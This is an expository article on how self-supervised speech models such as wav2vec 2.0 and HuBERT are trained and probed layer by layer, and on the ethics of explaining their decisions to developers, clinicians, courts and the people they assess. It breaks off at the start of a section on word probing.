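# Interpretability of Self-Supervised Speech Models and the Ethics of Explaining Their Decisions

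## How self-supervised speech models work and why their decisions are hard to explain

A self-supervised speech model is a neural network that learns from unlabelled recordings. During training, a program hides parts of each recording and the network learns to predict them from the rest. The trained network converts speech into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), which other programs can use to transcribe the speech, recognise the speaker or sort voices into categories. The best-known models are wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both from Facebook, and Microsoft's WavLM.

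Researchers have used these models to build systems that look for signs of Parkinson's disease, judge a speaker's emotion or compare two voices. A patient or a defendant may reasonably want to know the reason for such a judgement, but this is hard to provide because the numbers inside the model aren't labelled with what they represent. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers encode and how they lead to a particular output. For speech, this work is fairly new. *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* (Lentz, Chrupała and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for the Interspeech conference, describes speech technology as lagging behind computer vision and text processing in interpretability, even though its black-box networks are widely used.

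### From three seconds of sound to 1.4 million numbers

The models take as input 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second, called samples, so a three-second recording of a woman saying "I'll call you back tomorrow" becomes a list of 48,000 numbers. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a "base" model and a "large" one. The base model is easier to follow.

The recording first passes through a convolutional encoder, a stack of seven layers that slide small filters along the signal. The filters in the bottom layer cover 10 samples at a time and move forward by 5, which cuts the sequence to 9,599 steps. Each of the other six layers covers two or three steps of the layer below and moves forward by two, so the length roughly halves each time, to 4,799, 2,399, 1,199, 599, 299 and finally 149. Each of these 149 steps, called frames, covers 25 milliseconds of sound and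 starts 20 milliseconds after the previous one. At this stage, a frame consists of 512 numbers.

The frames then go through a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies large language models. The base model has twelve transformer layers. Each layer combines every frame's vector with information from the other frames to produce a new vector of 768 numbers, which is the model's representation of that frame at that layer. The 149 frames of the woman's sentence therefore produce 114,432 numbers per layer and 1,373,184 across all twelve, or about 29 for every sample in the original recording.

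### Training by filling in gaps

wav2vec 2.0 learns from something like a multiple-choice test. The training program picks 6.5% of the frames at random and hides each of them along with the nine that follow. These stretches can overlap, and in the end the gaps cover about 49% of the recording and last around 300 milliseconds on average. For each hidden frame, the model has to pick out the right content from 101 candidates: the true one and 100 distractors, which come from other hidden frames of the same recording. The candidates are simplified versions of the frames. A separate module replaces each frame's encoder output with a combination of two entries from two learned codebooks of 320 entries each, a kind of rounding that leaves at most 102,400 possibilities.

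The loss (the number that training tries to push down) for one hidden frame is:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(c, q) / 0.1) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′) / 0.1) ]

Here c is the transformer's output at the hidden frame, q is the true candidate, and sim is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The sum runs over all 101 candidates q′. The loss is near zero when c points towards the true candidate and away from the rest, and about 4.6 when c is equally similar to all the candidates. Baevski and colleagues add a smaller term that encourages the model to use all codebook entries equally often.

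The representations contain a lot of information about who is speaking, although it should be of little direct help in choosing between the 101 candidates, since they all share the woman's voice and microphone.

To train *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first ran k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, over 960 hours of audiobook recordings. It sorted the frames into 100 groups using 39 acoustic measurements per frame, and the group numbers served as labels. The model receives a recording with some frames hidden and is trained to predict the group number of each hidden frame, while its predictions for the visible frames do not count. After 250,000 training steps, Hsu and colleagues clustered the frames again, this time into 500 groups based on the model's own sixth-layer representations, and trained for another 400,000 steps on the new labels. The labels are crude, especially in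 the first round, but Hsu and colleagues argue that the model can learn the structure of speech from them as long as they are consistent. The groups correspond to speech sounds to some extent, but nobody defined which sound each group represents.

WavLM also learns by predicting the content of masked sections of audio. None of this training targets meaning, health or mood. The representations can contain any information that helps with the prediction, and nobody specifies in advance what that information is.

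This sets all three models apart from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which appears in much of the same literature. OpenAI trained Whisper on recordings paired with transcripts, so its target was text. A finding about Whisper therefore may not apply to HuBERT, or vice versa. There is some evidence that the training target matters. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, trained a transformer on labelled data to classify words and found that it used much more of the surrounding sound than HuBERT does. They did not measure Whisper, so their result only makes it likely that Whisper and HuBERT differ.

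### Adding a classifier

A pretrained model doesn't make decisions about people until developers add a classifier and train it on labelled examples. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers can either leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only the classifier on its representations, or continue training the network itself on the labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

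Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 for transcription by adding one randomly initialised layer on top. They trained only this layer for the first 10,000 updates, then trained the transformer as well, keeping the convolutional encoder fixed throughout. The large model had been pre-trained on about 53,000 hours of unlabelled audio. After fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings), it got 4.8% of words wrong on the easier of two test sets, with a separate language model helping with the decoding. Needing so little labelled data is a big part of the appeal in medicine, where labelled recordings are scarce. For example, PC-GITA, one of the Parkinson's datasets listed in *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Sheikh, Sahidullah and Kodrasi, 2025), contains 50 patients and 50 healthy speakers.

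A common way to answer a yes-or-no question about a speaker is to average a layer's 149 frame vectors into one vector of 768 numbers, multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. The answer is yes if the sum is above a threshold. This last step is transparent in the sense that anyone with access to the model can list all 768 products. But if the list showed that number 412 added 0.3 to the woman's score, neither she nor her doctor could do anything with that fact. Fine-tuning also changes the representations, so findings about the pretrained model may no longer apply.

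Older systems started from measurements that phoneticians had already defined. For example, *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS)* (Eyben, Scherer and colleagues, 2016) presents 18 basic descriptors for research on emotion and health in the voice. They include pitch, loudness, jitter (small irregularities in the length of successive vocal-fold cycles), shimmer (small irregularities in the strength of those cycles) and formants (the resonances of the vocal tract). Eyben and colleagues chose the descriptors for their link to physical changes in the voice, their track record in earlier studies and their theoretical importance. If a simple classifier gives someone a high score because of high jitter, a second expert can check the jitter by measuring it again.

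Naming each measurement doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the full set. Before GeMAPS, many researchers fed their classifiers thousands of automatically generated measurements, over 6,000 in some cases, and Eyben and colleagues call interpreting such large sets "nearly impossible". Using only measurements people understand may also reduce accuracy. Sheikh and colleagues cite work in which self-supervised representations outperformed interpretable features, both with several languages together and when moving from one language to another. The section on Parkinson's detection examines how much accuracy is lost.

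Researchers have found meaning in some combinations of the 768 numbers. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, averaged the representations over whole utterances and looked for the directions along which they vary most (each direction is a weighted mix of the original numbers). In WavLM, the strongest direction tracked pitch and the speaker's gender, and others tracked loudness or the second formant. When the researchers shifted the representations along the pitch direction and turned them back into sound, the average pitch changed from 100 to 300 hertz, while loudness changed by only about 5 decibels.

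The same method failed for jitter, shimmer, the first formant and the noisiness of the voice. Each correlated with some direction, but changing that direction did not change the property systematically. This limits medical uses, since jitter and shimmer are among the standard measures of voice quality. The correlations also come from small test sets (100 utterances by 10 speakers, all reading audiobooks), so it is unclear how well the named directions would work for, say, elderly patients on the phone.

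### What makes speech harder than text or tables

Decisions about speech are harder to explain than decisions about tables or text because audio isn't already divided into meaningful units. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, an explanation can refer to columns in the input table, such as income and existing debt. When a model classifies a film review, a researcher can delete the word "boring" and see whether the classification changes. In a speech recording, a single audio sample means nothing on its own, and people run their words together without the gaps that appear on a page. Mohamed and colleagues make the same point about training, where there is no finite vocabulary of speech for a model to predict.

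Even the units that linguists use cannot always be identified from the audio alone. Linguists distinguish phones, the sounds people produce, from phonemes, the categories that tell words apart. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, give the example of "speak" and "beak". The sound after the "s" in "speak" is very close to the one at the start of "beak", yet English speakers count the first as a "p" and the second as a "b". Without its context, a clip of that sound cannot be definitively classified as either.

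Anyone who wants to find the part of a recording that mattered must first decide how to divide it. Some researchers align the audio with a transcript and score whole words, which makes the results easy to read. But the model works on much shorter stretches, and it may be reacting to something that lasts half a syllable or runs across three words. *Explainability for Speech Models* (Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) recommends scoring the smallest units available and then adding up the scores for each word. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the size of the pieces affects the reliability of the result, and a later section covers it.

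Another difficulty is that the same vectors mix information about the words, the speaker and the room. The representation of "call" in the woman's sentence depends on the word, her vocal tract, her mood, whether she has a cold, and the echo in her kitchen. If the developers of a disease detector recorded the patients in a hospital and the healthy volunteers at home, the classifier could do very well just by recognising the room, and inspecting its 768 weights would not reveal this. Such a cue, which predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with the disease, is called a shortcut.

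The representations are particularly rich in information about the speaker. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, trained small classifiers on the representations of 11 models. For several speaker attributes, these classifiers did better than those trained on vectors from specialised speaker systems.

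Mixed information can still be separable, however. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that speaker and speech sound vary along nearly perpendicular directions in two models. Simple arithmetic can therefore remove much of the speaker information and leave the speech sounds mostly intact. Doing the same for illness or emotion would be useful but probably harder, since both show up as changes in pitch, timing and loudness, which also differ between speakers for unrelated reasons.

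Context adds to the problem because, after the transformer, a frame's vector describes more than its own 25 milliseconds. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*. They averaged all frames from the middle of voiced consonants (such as "b") and subtracted the average for unvoiced ones (such as "p"), which gives a direction for voicing. They then computed a second direction the same way, based on whether the previous sound was voiced. They propose that the two directions are close to perpendicular, and their results support this. If the model simply added up the sounds around a frame, the directions would be the same and nobody could tell which sound the voicing belonged to. A single frame carries separable information about the previous, current and next sound, and almost nothing about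 sounds two places away.

Meng and colleagues studied the same issue by cutting off the audio around a frame and measuring how much its representation changed. They estimate that HuBERT uses about two seconds on either side, which covers the entire recording for a frame in the middle of the woman's three-second sentence. Most of the influence comes from audio very close to the frame. The error rate for recognising phones from HuBERT's representations rose only from 11.9% to 13.7% when the model was limited to two seconds of past audio and 0.4 seconds of what follows. Even so, an explanation that points to one frame's vector does not identify a single moment in the recording.

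Finally, the explanations themselves can be hard to read. Most methods produce a heat map over the waveform or over a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A heat map over the ears in an image of a dog is easy to understand. On a waveform, people can see when something happened but can hardly make out pitch or speech sounds. Spectrograms show more information. Becker and colleagues, cited by Fucci and colleagues, used them to explain a classifier of speakers' gender and found that the low frequencies, where pitch is found, got higher scores. But Fucci and colleagues note that reading such explanations takes training.

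Some researchers have proposed audible heat maps, which let people listen to the parts of a recording that were important to a model's decision. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) describes this idea but finds that most methods for audio still only highlight parts of the input or hand-crafted features, without explaining what the hidden representations encode. Listening seems to make explanations more accessible to laypeople, but they still have to guess whether the vowel, the pitch or background noise affected the decision.

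### Kinds of explanation and the people who want them

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across many inputs, for example that a dementia detector relies mostly on pauses. A local explanation describes why it gave one particular output. The two can differ, because a detector that generally relies on pauses might still have flagged a particular woman because of a noisy line. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, Loredan (2026) matches global explanations to the stage before a decision under EU data protection law, and local explanations to the stage after it.

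Explanations also differ in where they come from. A model is interpretable by design if its decisions pass through quantities a person can name and check. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* gives the example of a decision tree for loan applications, where anyone can trace the steps. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards, by a separate method, for a model that wasn't built to be understood. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2023), warned in a presentation on explainable AI that post-hoc explanations are "not a silver bullet". Most explanations of self-supervised speech models are post-hoc.

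The main worry about post-hoc explanations is faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what determined the output. Fucci and colleagues call this accuracy and contrast it with meaningfulness, whether the user can understand the explanation. For speech, the two often conflict. Scores for thousands of tiny time-frequency cells may be closer to what the model does, but a person can read scores for five words. A readable explanation can also be wrong. For a dementia detector, "The score is high because of long pauses" sounds convincing whether or not the pauses affected the score.

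How much of each property an explanation needs depends on who will use it. A developer wants to find errors and shortcuts before the system is deployed. Global explanations are the most useful for this, and it doesn't matter much if understanding them takes a spectrogram and a week of experiments.

Clinicians need explanations that are closer to how they judge voices themselves. According to Sheikh and colleagues, they usually do this by ear on fixed scales, such as one that covers overall severity, roughness, breathiness, weakness and strain. Agreement between clinicians can be low, so a second opinion from a machine has some appeal. But an unexplained score is of little use to a doctor when it contradicts what she hears. If the explanation is that the voice is unusually breathy, she can listen again for breathiness and disagree if she doesn't hear it.

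To decide how much weight a piece of evidence deserves, a court needs to know how often the method goes wrong under conditions like those of the case. The opposing side needs enough detail for its own expert to challenge the result. Forensic scientists disagree about whether this requires an explanation of the model's workings or just good test results.

Researchers have written least about the people these systems judge. Fucci and colleagues say that they leave the needs of specific groups out of their paper, and they expect it to appeal more to developers and speech therapists than to ordinary users. If a system flagged the woman in the recording for Parkinson's, she would probably want to know why it chose Parkinson's rather than a sore throat. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) calls such explanations contrastive ("why P rather than Q?") and argues that they are closer to how people reason,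 but that nobody had yet applied them to speech-to-text models. She would also want to know what she could contest, such as a bad recording or a language the developers never tested.

Faithfulness arguably matters more to the person being scored than to anyone else on this list. A developer with a wrong explanation loses some time and runs another experiment, but the person being scored might use her only appeal to argue about her pauses when line noise produced the score.

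## Layer by layer through wav2vec 2.0

Each layer of a speech model produces its own vectors. In layer-wise analysis, researchers measure how strongly each layer's vectors relate to a known property, such as pitch or the identity of a word, and plot the result from the bottom of the network to the top. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) applied this method to wav2vec 2.0 and found that the lower layers mostly represent acoustic properties, while the middle layers carry the most information about speech sounds, words and, to a small extent, meaning. Towards the top, the vectors become more like the input again. Many later studies borrow the paper's methods, and some have revised the explanation for what happens in the top layers.

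### Comparing vectors with a reference

Researchers usually test whether vectors contain a property by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it. The score depends on how they design and train the probe, so Pasad and colleagues compared the vectors with reference data instead.

If the word "call" in "I'll call you back tomorrow" lasts 300 milliseconds, it covers about 15 frames, so each layer has 15 vectors for it. Pasad and colleagues would average these into one. For single phones, they averaged only the middle third of the frames, because the edges of a sound blend into its neighbours. Their recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks.

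The study used a separate reference for each kind of information. For acoustics, it used 80 measurements of the energy in different frequency bands (mel filter bank features). For pronunciation, it used vectors for written words, which another network had learned to place close to the vectors for recordings of the same words. For meaning, it used GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text, in which words with similar uses have similar vectors.

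A layer's vector and a GloVe vector can have different lengths, and the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth number in the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gets around this by comparing weighted sums:

ρ₁ = max over v, w of corr(vᵀX, wᵀY)

Here X is the layer's vector for a spoken word, Y is the reference vector for the same word, and v and w are lists of weights. The product vᵀX multiplies each number in X by its weight and adds up the results, giving one number per word. CCA finds the weights for which the two sums, vᵀX and wᵀY, rise and fall together most closely over thousands of examples. It then finds the pair of weight lists with the next-highest correlation, ρ₂, whose sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This continues until there are as many correlations as numbers in the shorter vector.

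Standard CCA takes the plain average of these correlations (or their sum). That gives a direction that hardly matters to the vectors as much say as one that accounts for most of their variation, so chance correlations can distort the result. Pasad and colleagues used a variant, projection-weighted CCA:

score = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ

The weight αᵢ is larger when the i-th direction accounts for more of the input. The result depends on which of the two sets of vectors supplies the weights, so the final score is the mean of both results. The highest possible score is 1.

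Phones and words are labels rather than vectors, and for these the 2021 study used mutual information. The researchers sorted a layer's vectors into clusters (500 for phones, 5,000 for words) and calculated how much the cluster reveals about the label:

I(C; L) = Σ p(c, l) · log [ p(c, l) / (p(c) p(l)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of cluster c and label l. It is zero if clusters and labels are unrelated, and it reaches its maximum if every cluster contains only one label. The maximum possible value in the study was 3.6 for the 39 phones and 6.2 for the 500 words.

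They also ran two tests that involve no training. In one, they took 2.9 million pairs of recorded words and checked whether recordings of the same word had more similar vectors than recordings of different words. In the other, they took 11 standard lists of word pairs that people had rated for similarity in meaning and checked whether the vectors produced a similar ranking.

### Up towards words and back towards sound

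wav2vec 2.0 starts from raw air-pressure measurements, but its convolutional encoder ends up computing something close to the frequency measurements that engineers designed by hand. In the large models, the CCA score with the mel features stays above 0.75 from the fourth convolutional layer to the second transformer layer.

In the 12-layer base model, information about phones and word identity is highest around layers 6 and 7, and similarity to GloVe peaks at layers 7 and 8. In the 24-layer large model trained on 60,000 hours of audio, word identity is about equally strong from layer 12 to layer 18, and meaning is strongest from layer 14 to layer 16. Phone information peaks at layer 11 and again around layers 18 and 19, with a dip in between. Pasad and colleagues suggest that the layers in the dip concentrate on words and context and keep less detail about individual sounds. They attribute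 the dip to the larger training set, because a model of the same size trained on 960 hours did not show it.

The weakest evidence is for word meaning. The best layer matched the human similarity ratings more closely than a comparison of the words' spelling or pronunciation did, so its vectors contain information beyond form. But it matched them less closely than GloVe and Speech2Vec, a model built to learn word meaning from speech, did.

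Above the middle, the curves reverse and the layers become more similar to the output of the convolutional encoder. Pasad and colleagues call this "autoencoder-style" behaviour, after networks that compress their input and then reproduce it. This fits the training task, in which the model chooses among candidates made from the encoder's output.

A curve can fall even if the model still has the information, because Pasad and colleagues measured only the frames inside each word or phone, and a transformer can move information to other frames in the recording. At least one of the last two layers usually broke the trend of the layers below, but this break disappeared when the researchers hid some frames, as in training, and looked only at those. The top of the network seems to work as intended only on hidden frames, whereas someone using the model for a diagnosis would feed it the complete recording.

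### Fine-tuning rewrites the top layers

Pasad and colleagues also compared each layer before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition. The upper layers changed the most and no longer became more similar to the input. In the large model, information about word identity improved throughout layers 19 to 24. Phone information did not always improve, and the measures of meaning gained much less, which makes sense because a system can transcribe words correctly without representing their meaning.

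If the top layers have to change this much, their pretrained weights may be a poor starting point. To test this, the researchers reset the top one to three layers of the base model to random values before fine-tuning. With ten minutes of labelled speech, resetting three layers cut the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1% on the easier test set and from 56.7% to 51.8% on the harder one. With ten hours, resetting one layer cut it only from 11.3% to 10.9% on the easier set. This is useful evidence that the layer profiles describe something real, because a prediction based on them held up in a separate experiment.

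It also means that a profile of the pretrained model is a poor guide to the upper layers of a fine-tuned one. *INSIDESSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) found a similar split in data2vec, another self-supervised model. The paper measured how sharply the vectors change direction from one frame to the next in published versions of data2vec fine-tuned on 10 minutes, 100 hours or 960 hours of labelled speech. The amount of labelled data made almost no difference up to layer 8, but from layer 9 onward the versions diverged.

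### Why HuBERT keeps its words near the top

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) extended the method to 11 models in *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. They also fixed a weakness of the earlier work, which had in effect computed its CCA scores on the same data used to find the weights. With 768 numbers to combine, some correlation will appear by chance, so they found the weights on one part of the data and tested them on another. The curves kept their general shape. In a randomly initialised network, the representations hardly changed from layer to layer, so the patterns come from training rather than from the architecture.

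The return towards the input is strong in wav2vec 2.0 and its relatives but weaker in HuBERT and WavLM, where phone and word information is in higher layers. Pasad and colleagues linked the layer patterns to the training objective, but suspected that the source of the targets mattered more than the form of the loss. The loss is contrastive in wav2vec 2.0 (a choice among candidates) and predictive in HuBERT.

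Huo and Dunbar (2025) tested this in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. They built a version of HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss, then trained it and the standard HuBERT for the usual two rounds, the first with labels from acoustic measurements and the second with labels from a first-round model. The number of rounds made more difference than the loss. After one round, the correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7 and fell almost to its starting level by the top layer. After two rounds, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. They also trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for as many updates as two rounds of HuBERT combined, and it still looked like a first-round model, which rules out longer training as the explanation.

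This is probably because the top layers have to produce whatever the labels require. When the labels come from acoustic measurements, the last layers have to represent acoustic detail again. Labels taken from a middle layer of an earlier model already leave out much of that detail, so the network can keep its information about speech sounds and words through to the top layer. Huo and Dunbar tested only base-size models, and only for phonemes, words and speakers.

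In *Investigating the 'Autoencoder Behavior' in Speech Self-Supervised Models*, Vielzeuf (2024) used the same idea to change the profile on purpose. He trained HuBERT in ten rounds instead of two, made the later rounds longer and took the labels from progressively higher layers. The best layer for word information moved from 9 to 11. A variant that also increased the number of clusters matched the original's final error rate in 847 GPU hours instead of 1,900.

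### Words, grammar and meaning

Pasad, Chien and colleagues, in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, compared word-level information in ten models. In all of them, information about pronunciation peaked in lower layers than information about grammar or meaning. In the base models, information about grammar and meaning peaked in the same layers. Most of the information about a word's identity was near the middle of the word, and a single frame from there correlated with word identity as strongly as the average of all the word's frames did.

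Their work also shows that models with similar CCA scores can differ in how easily word information can be extracted from them. The models correlated about equally well with word identity, but when the researchers averaged each word's frames and compared the averages, wav2vec 2.0 was much worse at telling words apart. After they trained a small recurrent network on the frames, the gap nearly closed, with a precision of 0.93 for wav2vec 2.0, 0.94 for HuBERT and 0.95 for WavLM.

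He, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied sentences rather than words in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*. They used a speech synthesiser to generate 116,300 pairs of English sentences that differ in a single word or ending, such as "A spotlight worries Jason" and "A spotlight worry Jason". The pairs cover 71 tasks, 67 on grammar and four on facts about the world, such as that a kettle, unlike a hammer, is used for boiling. They trained a simple classifier on each layer of 16 speech encoders to tell the acceptable sentences from the unacceptable ones.

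At their best layers, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM scored over 90% on syntax and 80–90% on word endings, but only around 60% on the factual pairs, where guessing gives 50%. All three did better than the encoders of speech recognisers trained on transcripts. The self-supervised models' accuracy peaked in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last few, while the recognisers' accuracy held steady or kept improving.

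The 90% figure needs some caution. Untrained networks also scored above chance on syntax, so part of the difference between the sentences must already be in the sound. He and colleagues used a single, clean synthetic voice, and real speakers in noisy rooms might produce different curves. For grammar, their classifiers worked best on frames about 500 milliseconds before the critical word. The model has access to the whole recording, so this timing doesn't prove that it predicts the word, as He and colleagues themselves say.

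In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the late drop with Huo and Dunbar's finding that HuBERT retains word information near the top. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch and measured nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to the grammatical links between words. In second-round HuBERT, phones, syllables and word forms remained strong in the final layers while meaning and grammar dropped off, so a single profile for "language" would be misleading.

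A wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of environmental sound without speech served as a control. The models trained on Dutch generally did better than the control, though not at every layer. Layer 6 of first-round HuBERT, which supplied the labels for the second round, scored no higher on grammar than the control. The second-round model still represented grammar better, so training can produce structure that was barely present in the labels.

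### Where the speaker goes

A model that only needs to predict what comes next might be expected to discard information about the speaker's voice in its later layers. Huo and Dunbar found that speaker information fell in HuBERT's final layers after the second round of training, and fell further after a third. In Janse van Rensburg and colleagues' comparison of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, most voice characteristics also correlated more strongly with layers 1 to 10 than with later ones.

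Chiu and colleagues found a more complicated pattern across 11 models when they studied speaker identity, gender, pitch, tempo, loudness and emotion. Pitch peaked at the convolutional encoder or the first transformer layer in every model. Tempo peaked late, at layer 11 of 12 in the base version of HuBERT and at the last layer of its 24-layer and 48-layer versions. Speaker identity was generally easiest to recognise in the lower layers and then declined, but in some of the larger models it rose again in the final layers. Chiu and colleagues had not expected this rise and do not establish its cause. Vectors from the top layers of a large model may therefore still reveal who is speaking, so it is worth checking them before assuming that they don't.

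The best layers that Chiu and colleagues report are less certain than the overall trend, because the test set has only 200 utterances and each one changes the accuracy by half a percentage point. The emotion accuracies of 89–95.5% are also less impressive than they look, because about 84% of the full dataset comes from two collections in which every recording is labelled "neutral". A classifier could score highly by always answering "neutral" or by recognising which collection a recording came from. Either strategy would produce the flat curve across layers that they report for emotion.

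Studies disagree about where wav2vec 2.0 encodes speaker identity most strongly. Huo and Dunbar found that the correlation with speaker identity was highest in the final layers, as in first-round HuBERT. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda trained linear classifiers on the model and found that speaker recognition got worse towards the final layers. The two studies used different measures and different copies of the model, and either difference could explain the conflict.

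### Profiles without labels

*INSIDESSL* also describes layers without choosing a property in advance. One of its measures is entropy:

E = −Σ λᵣ log λᵣ

Here λᵣ is the share of the vectors' total size that lies along the r-th direction. The entropy is high when a recording's vectors spread over many directions and low when a few directions account for nearly all of their total size. In most of the models Sadok and Alameda-Pineda tested, the entropy started at about 82% of its maximum and declined only to about 75%. In the base version of wav2vec 2.0, it dropped sharply at layer 11, to nearly the level of a plain spectrogram.

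Two other measurements point to the same layers. The researchers added noise to recordings, shifted their pitch or blanked out short stretches, and checked how well the altered versions matched the originals. The mismatch in wav2vec 2.0 rose from 1.0 to 3.0 on their scale over the last two layers. They also trained decoders to turn one layer's vectors back into sound, then gave those decoders vectors from other layers. The spoken content survived well across layers 1 to 10 of wav2vec 2.0 but broke down at layer 11.

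Sadok and Alameda-Pineda mention the step that rounds frames to codebook entries as a possible cause, but say they can't rule out others. The effect may be the same one that Pasad and colleagues saw in the last two layers in 2021, which went away when they looked only at hidden frames. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses this model's last layer by default is probably using one of its worst layers.

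### How the profile forms during training

In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) saved copies of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 throughout training and tested every layer of each copy. For phonemes, they trained small classifiers to recognise 38 categories and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real cases the classifier finds.

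Layer 5 was the best for phonemes at the end of HuBERT's first round (250,000 updates), and layer 9 was the best in the second. The F1 score of the best layer was 0.18 after 100 updates, 0.60 after 50,000 and 0.76 at the end of the second round. The second round trains a new, randomly initialised network on different labels rather than continuing with the first network. To check that the labels made the difference, Tanibata and colleagues compared the two networks after 250,000 updates each, and the best layers were still 5 and 9.

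The exact numbers are less reliable than they appear, because layer 5 scored highest by less than 0.002 and the researchers trained each model only once. Averages over groups of layers are better evidence. From the end of the first round to the end of the second, average F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.74 in layers 5 to 8 and from 0.61 to 0.74 in layers 10 to 12, but only from 0.67 to 0.68 in layers 1 to 3. In wav2vec 2.0, which has no second round, the best layer was 7 or 8 from about 20,000 updates onward.

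Pitch in hertz was always easiest to read from layer 1. Pitch relative to the speaker's norm was easiest to read from the middle layers, though the differences between layers were small. Relative pitch probably matters more for judging emotion, because a pitch that signals excitement in one person is normal for another.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues found that the overall layer pattern appeared between 10,000 and 50,000 training updates and then changed little. Acoustic information appeared first and grammar last. In the wav2vec 2.0 model they followed most closely, word classes became clearer than in the non-speech model only after about 25,000 updates, and the links between words did so only after about 50,000.

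### Choosing a layer for a task

Layer profiles help developers who want to put a classifier on top of a frozen model. Developers commonly feed the classifier a weighted mixture of all the layers and learn the weights in training. In the 11-model study, Pasad and colleagues compared this with using one layer at a time, for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. For speech recognition, the best single layer beat the mixture by a relative 4–9% in three of the models. It was never one of the final two layers.

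Testing every layer on the real task takes a lot of computing. The CCA score for word identity takes much less, and it ranked the layers in nearly the same order as task performance did, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.66 for the weights learned in the mixture, so a large weight is not a reliable sign that a layer is useful. But the tasks were all about language, and the word score would be a poor guide for a task about the voice. *INSPIRE* (2026), a benchmark for finding recordings that match a written instruction, used HuBERT and WavLM to search by speaker, style and content, and no single layer was best for all three.

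The table shows how far apart the best layers can be in two models with 12 transformer layers. Layer 0 is the convolutional encoder.

| Property | wav2vec 2.0 base | HuBERT base | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch level (high, normal, low) | 0 | 0 | Chiu and colleagues |
| Pitch in hertz | 1 | 1 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Gender | 3 | 3 | Chiu and colleagues |
| Pitch relative to the speaker's range | 5 | 7 | Tanibata and colleagues |
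| Speaker identity | 9 | 4 | Chiu and colleagues |
| Word stress | 8 | 7 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Phoneme identity | 7–8 | 9 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Telling words apart | 8 | 9 | Pasad and colleagues |
| Tempo | 9 | 11 | Chiu and colleagues |

No such table can show in advance which layer to use for detecting an illness, because the symptoms may affect pitch, tempo and articulation at once. Developers of clinical systems usually have to compare layers on patient recordings, as the section on Parkinson's detection describes.

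### One profile for every speaker

A layer profile is a global explanation. It can show a developer that the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 are a bad basis for a classifier, or that a layer chosen for its information about words also contains information that identifies the speaker. It can't explain a decision about one person. CCA measures how two quantities vary together over thousands of words, and a single recording doesn't provide enough variation to calculate it. A developer can run a probe on a single recording, but the probe only predicts a property such as the phoneme or the pitch.

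Suppose a Parkinson's detector built on layer 9 of HuBERT flags the woman who said "I'll call you back tomorrow". Her doctor can learn from the profile that this layer is good for recognising phonemes, at least in recordings of English speakers reading aloud. The profile would be the same for a patient the detector had cleared. It also doesn't show whether the detector uses the phoneme information, since a probe can find information in a layer that has no effect on the detector's output.

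## Do speech models know words? What a probe can and cannot show

A probe that recognises the word "call" from HuBERT's vectors may be detecting a representation of the word or only its sounds. Few English words sound exactly alike, so a probe could tell most words apart even if the model represented only phonemes. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) tried to separate the two possibilities in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They subtracted the phoneme information from the vectors and found that a probe could still recognise most words in some of the later layers.

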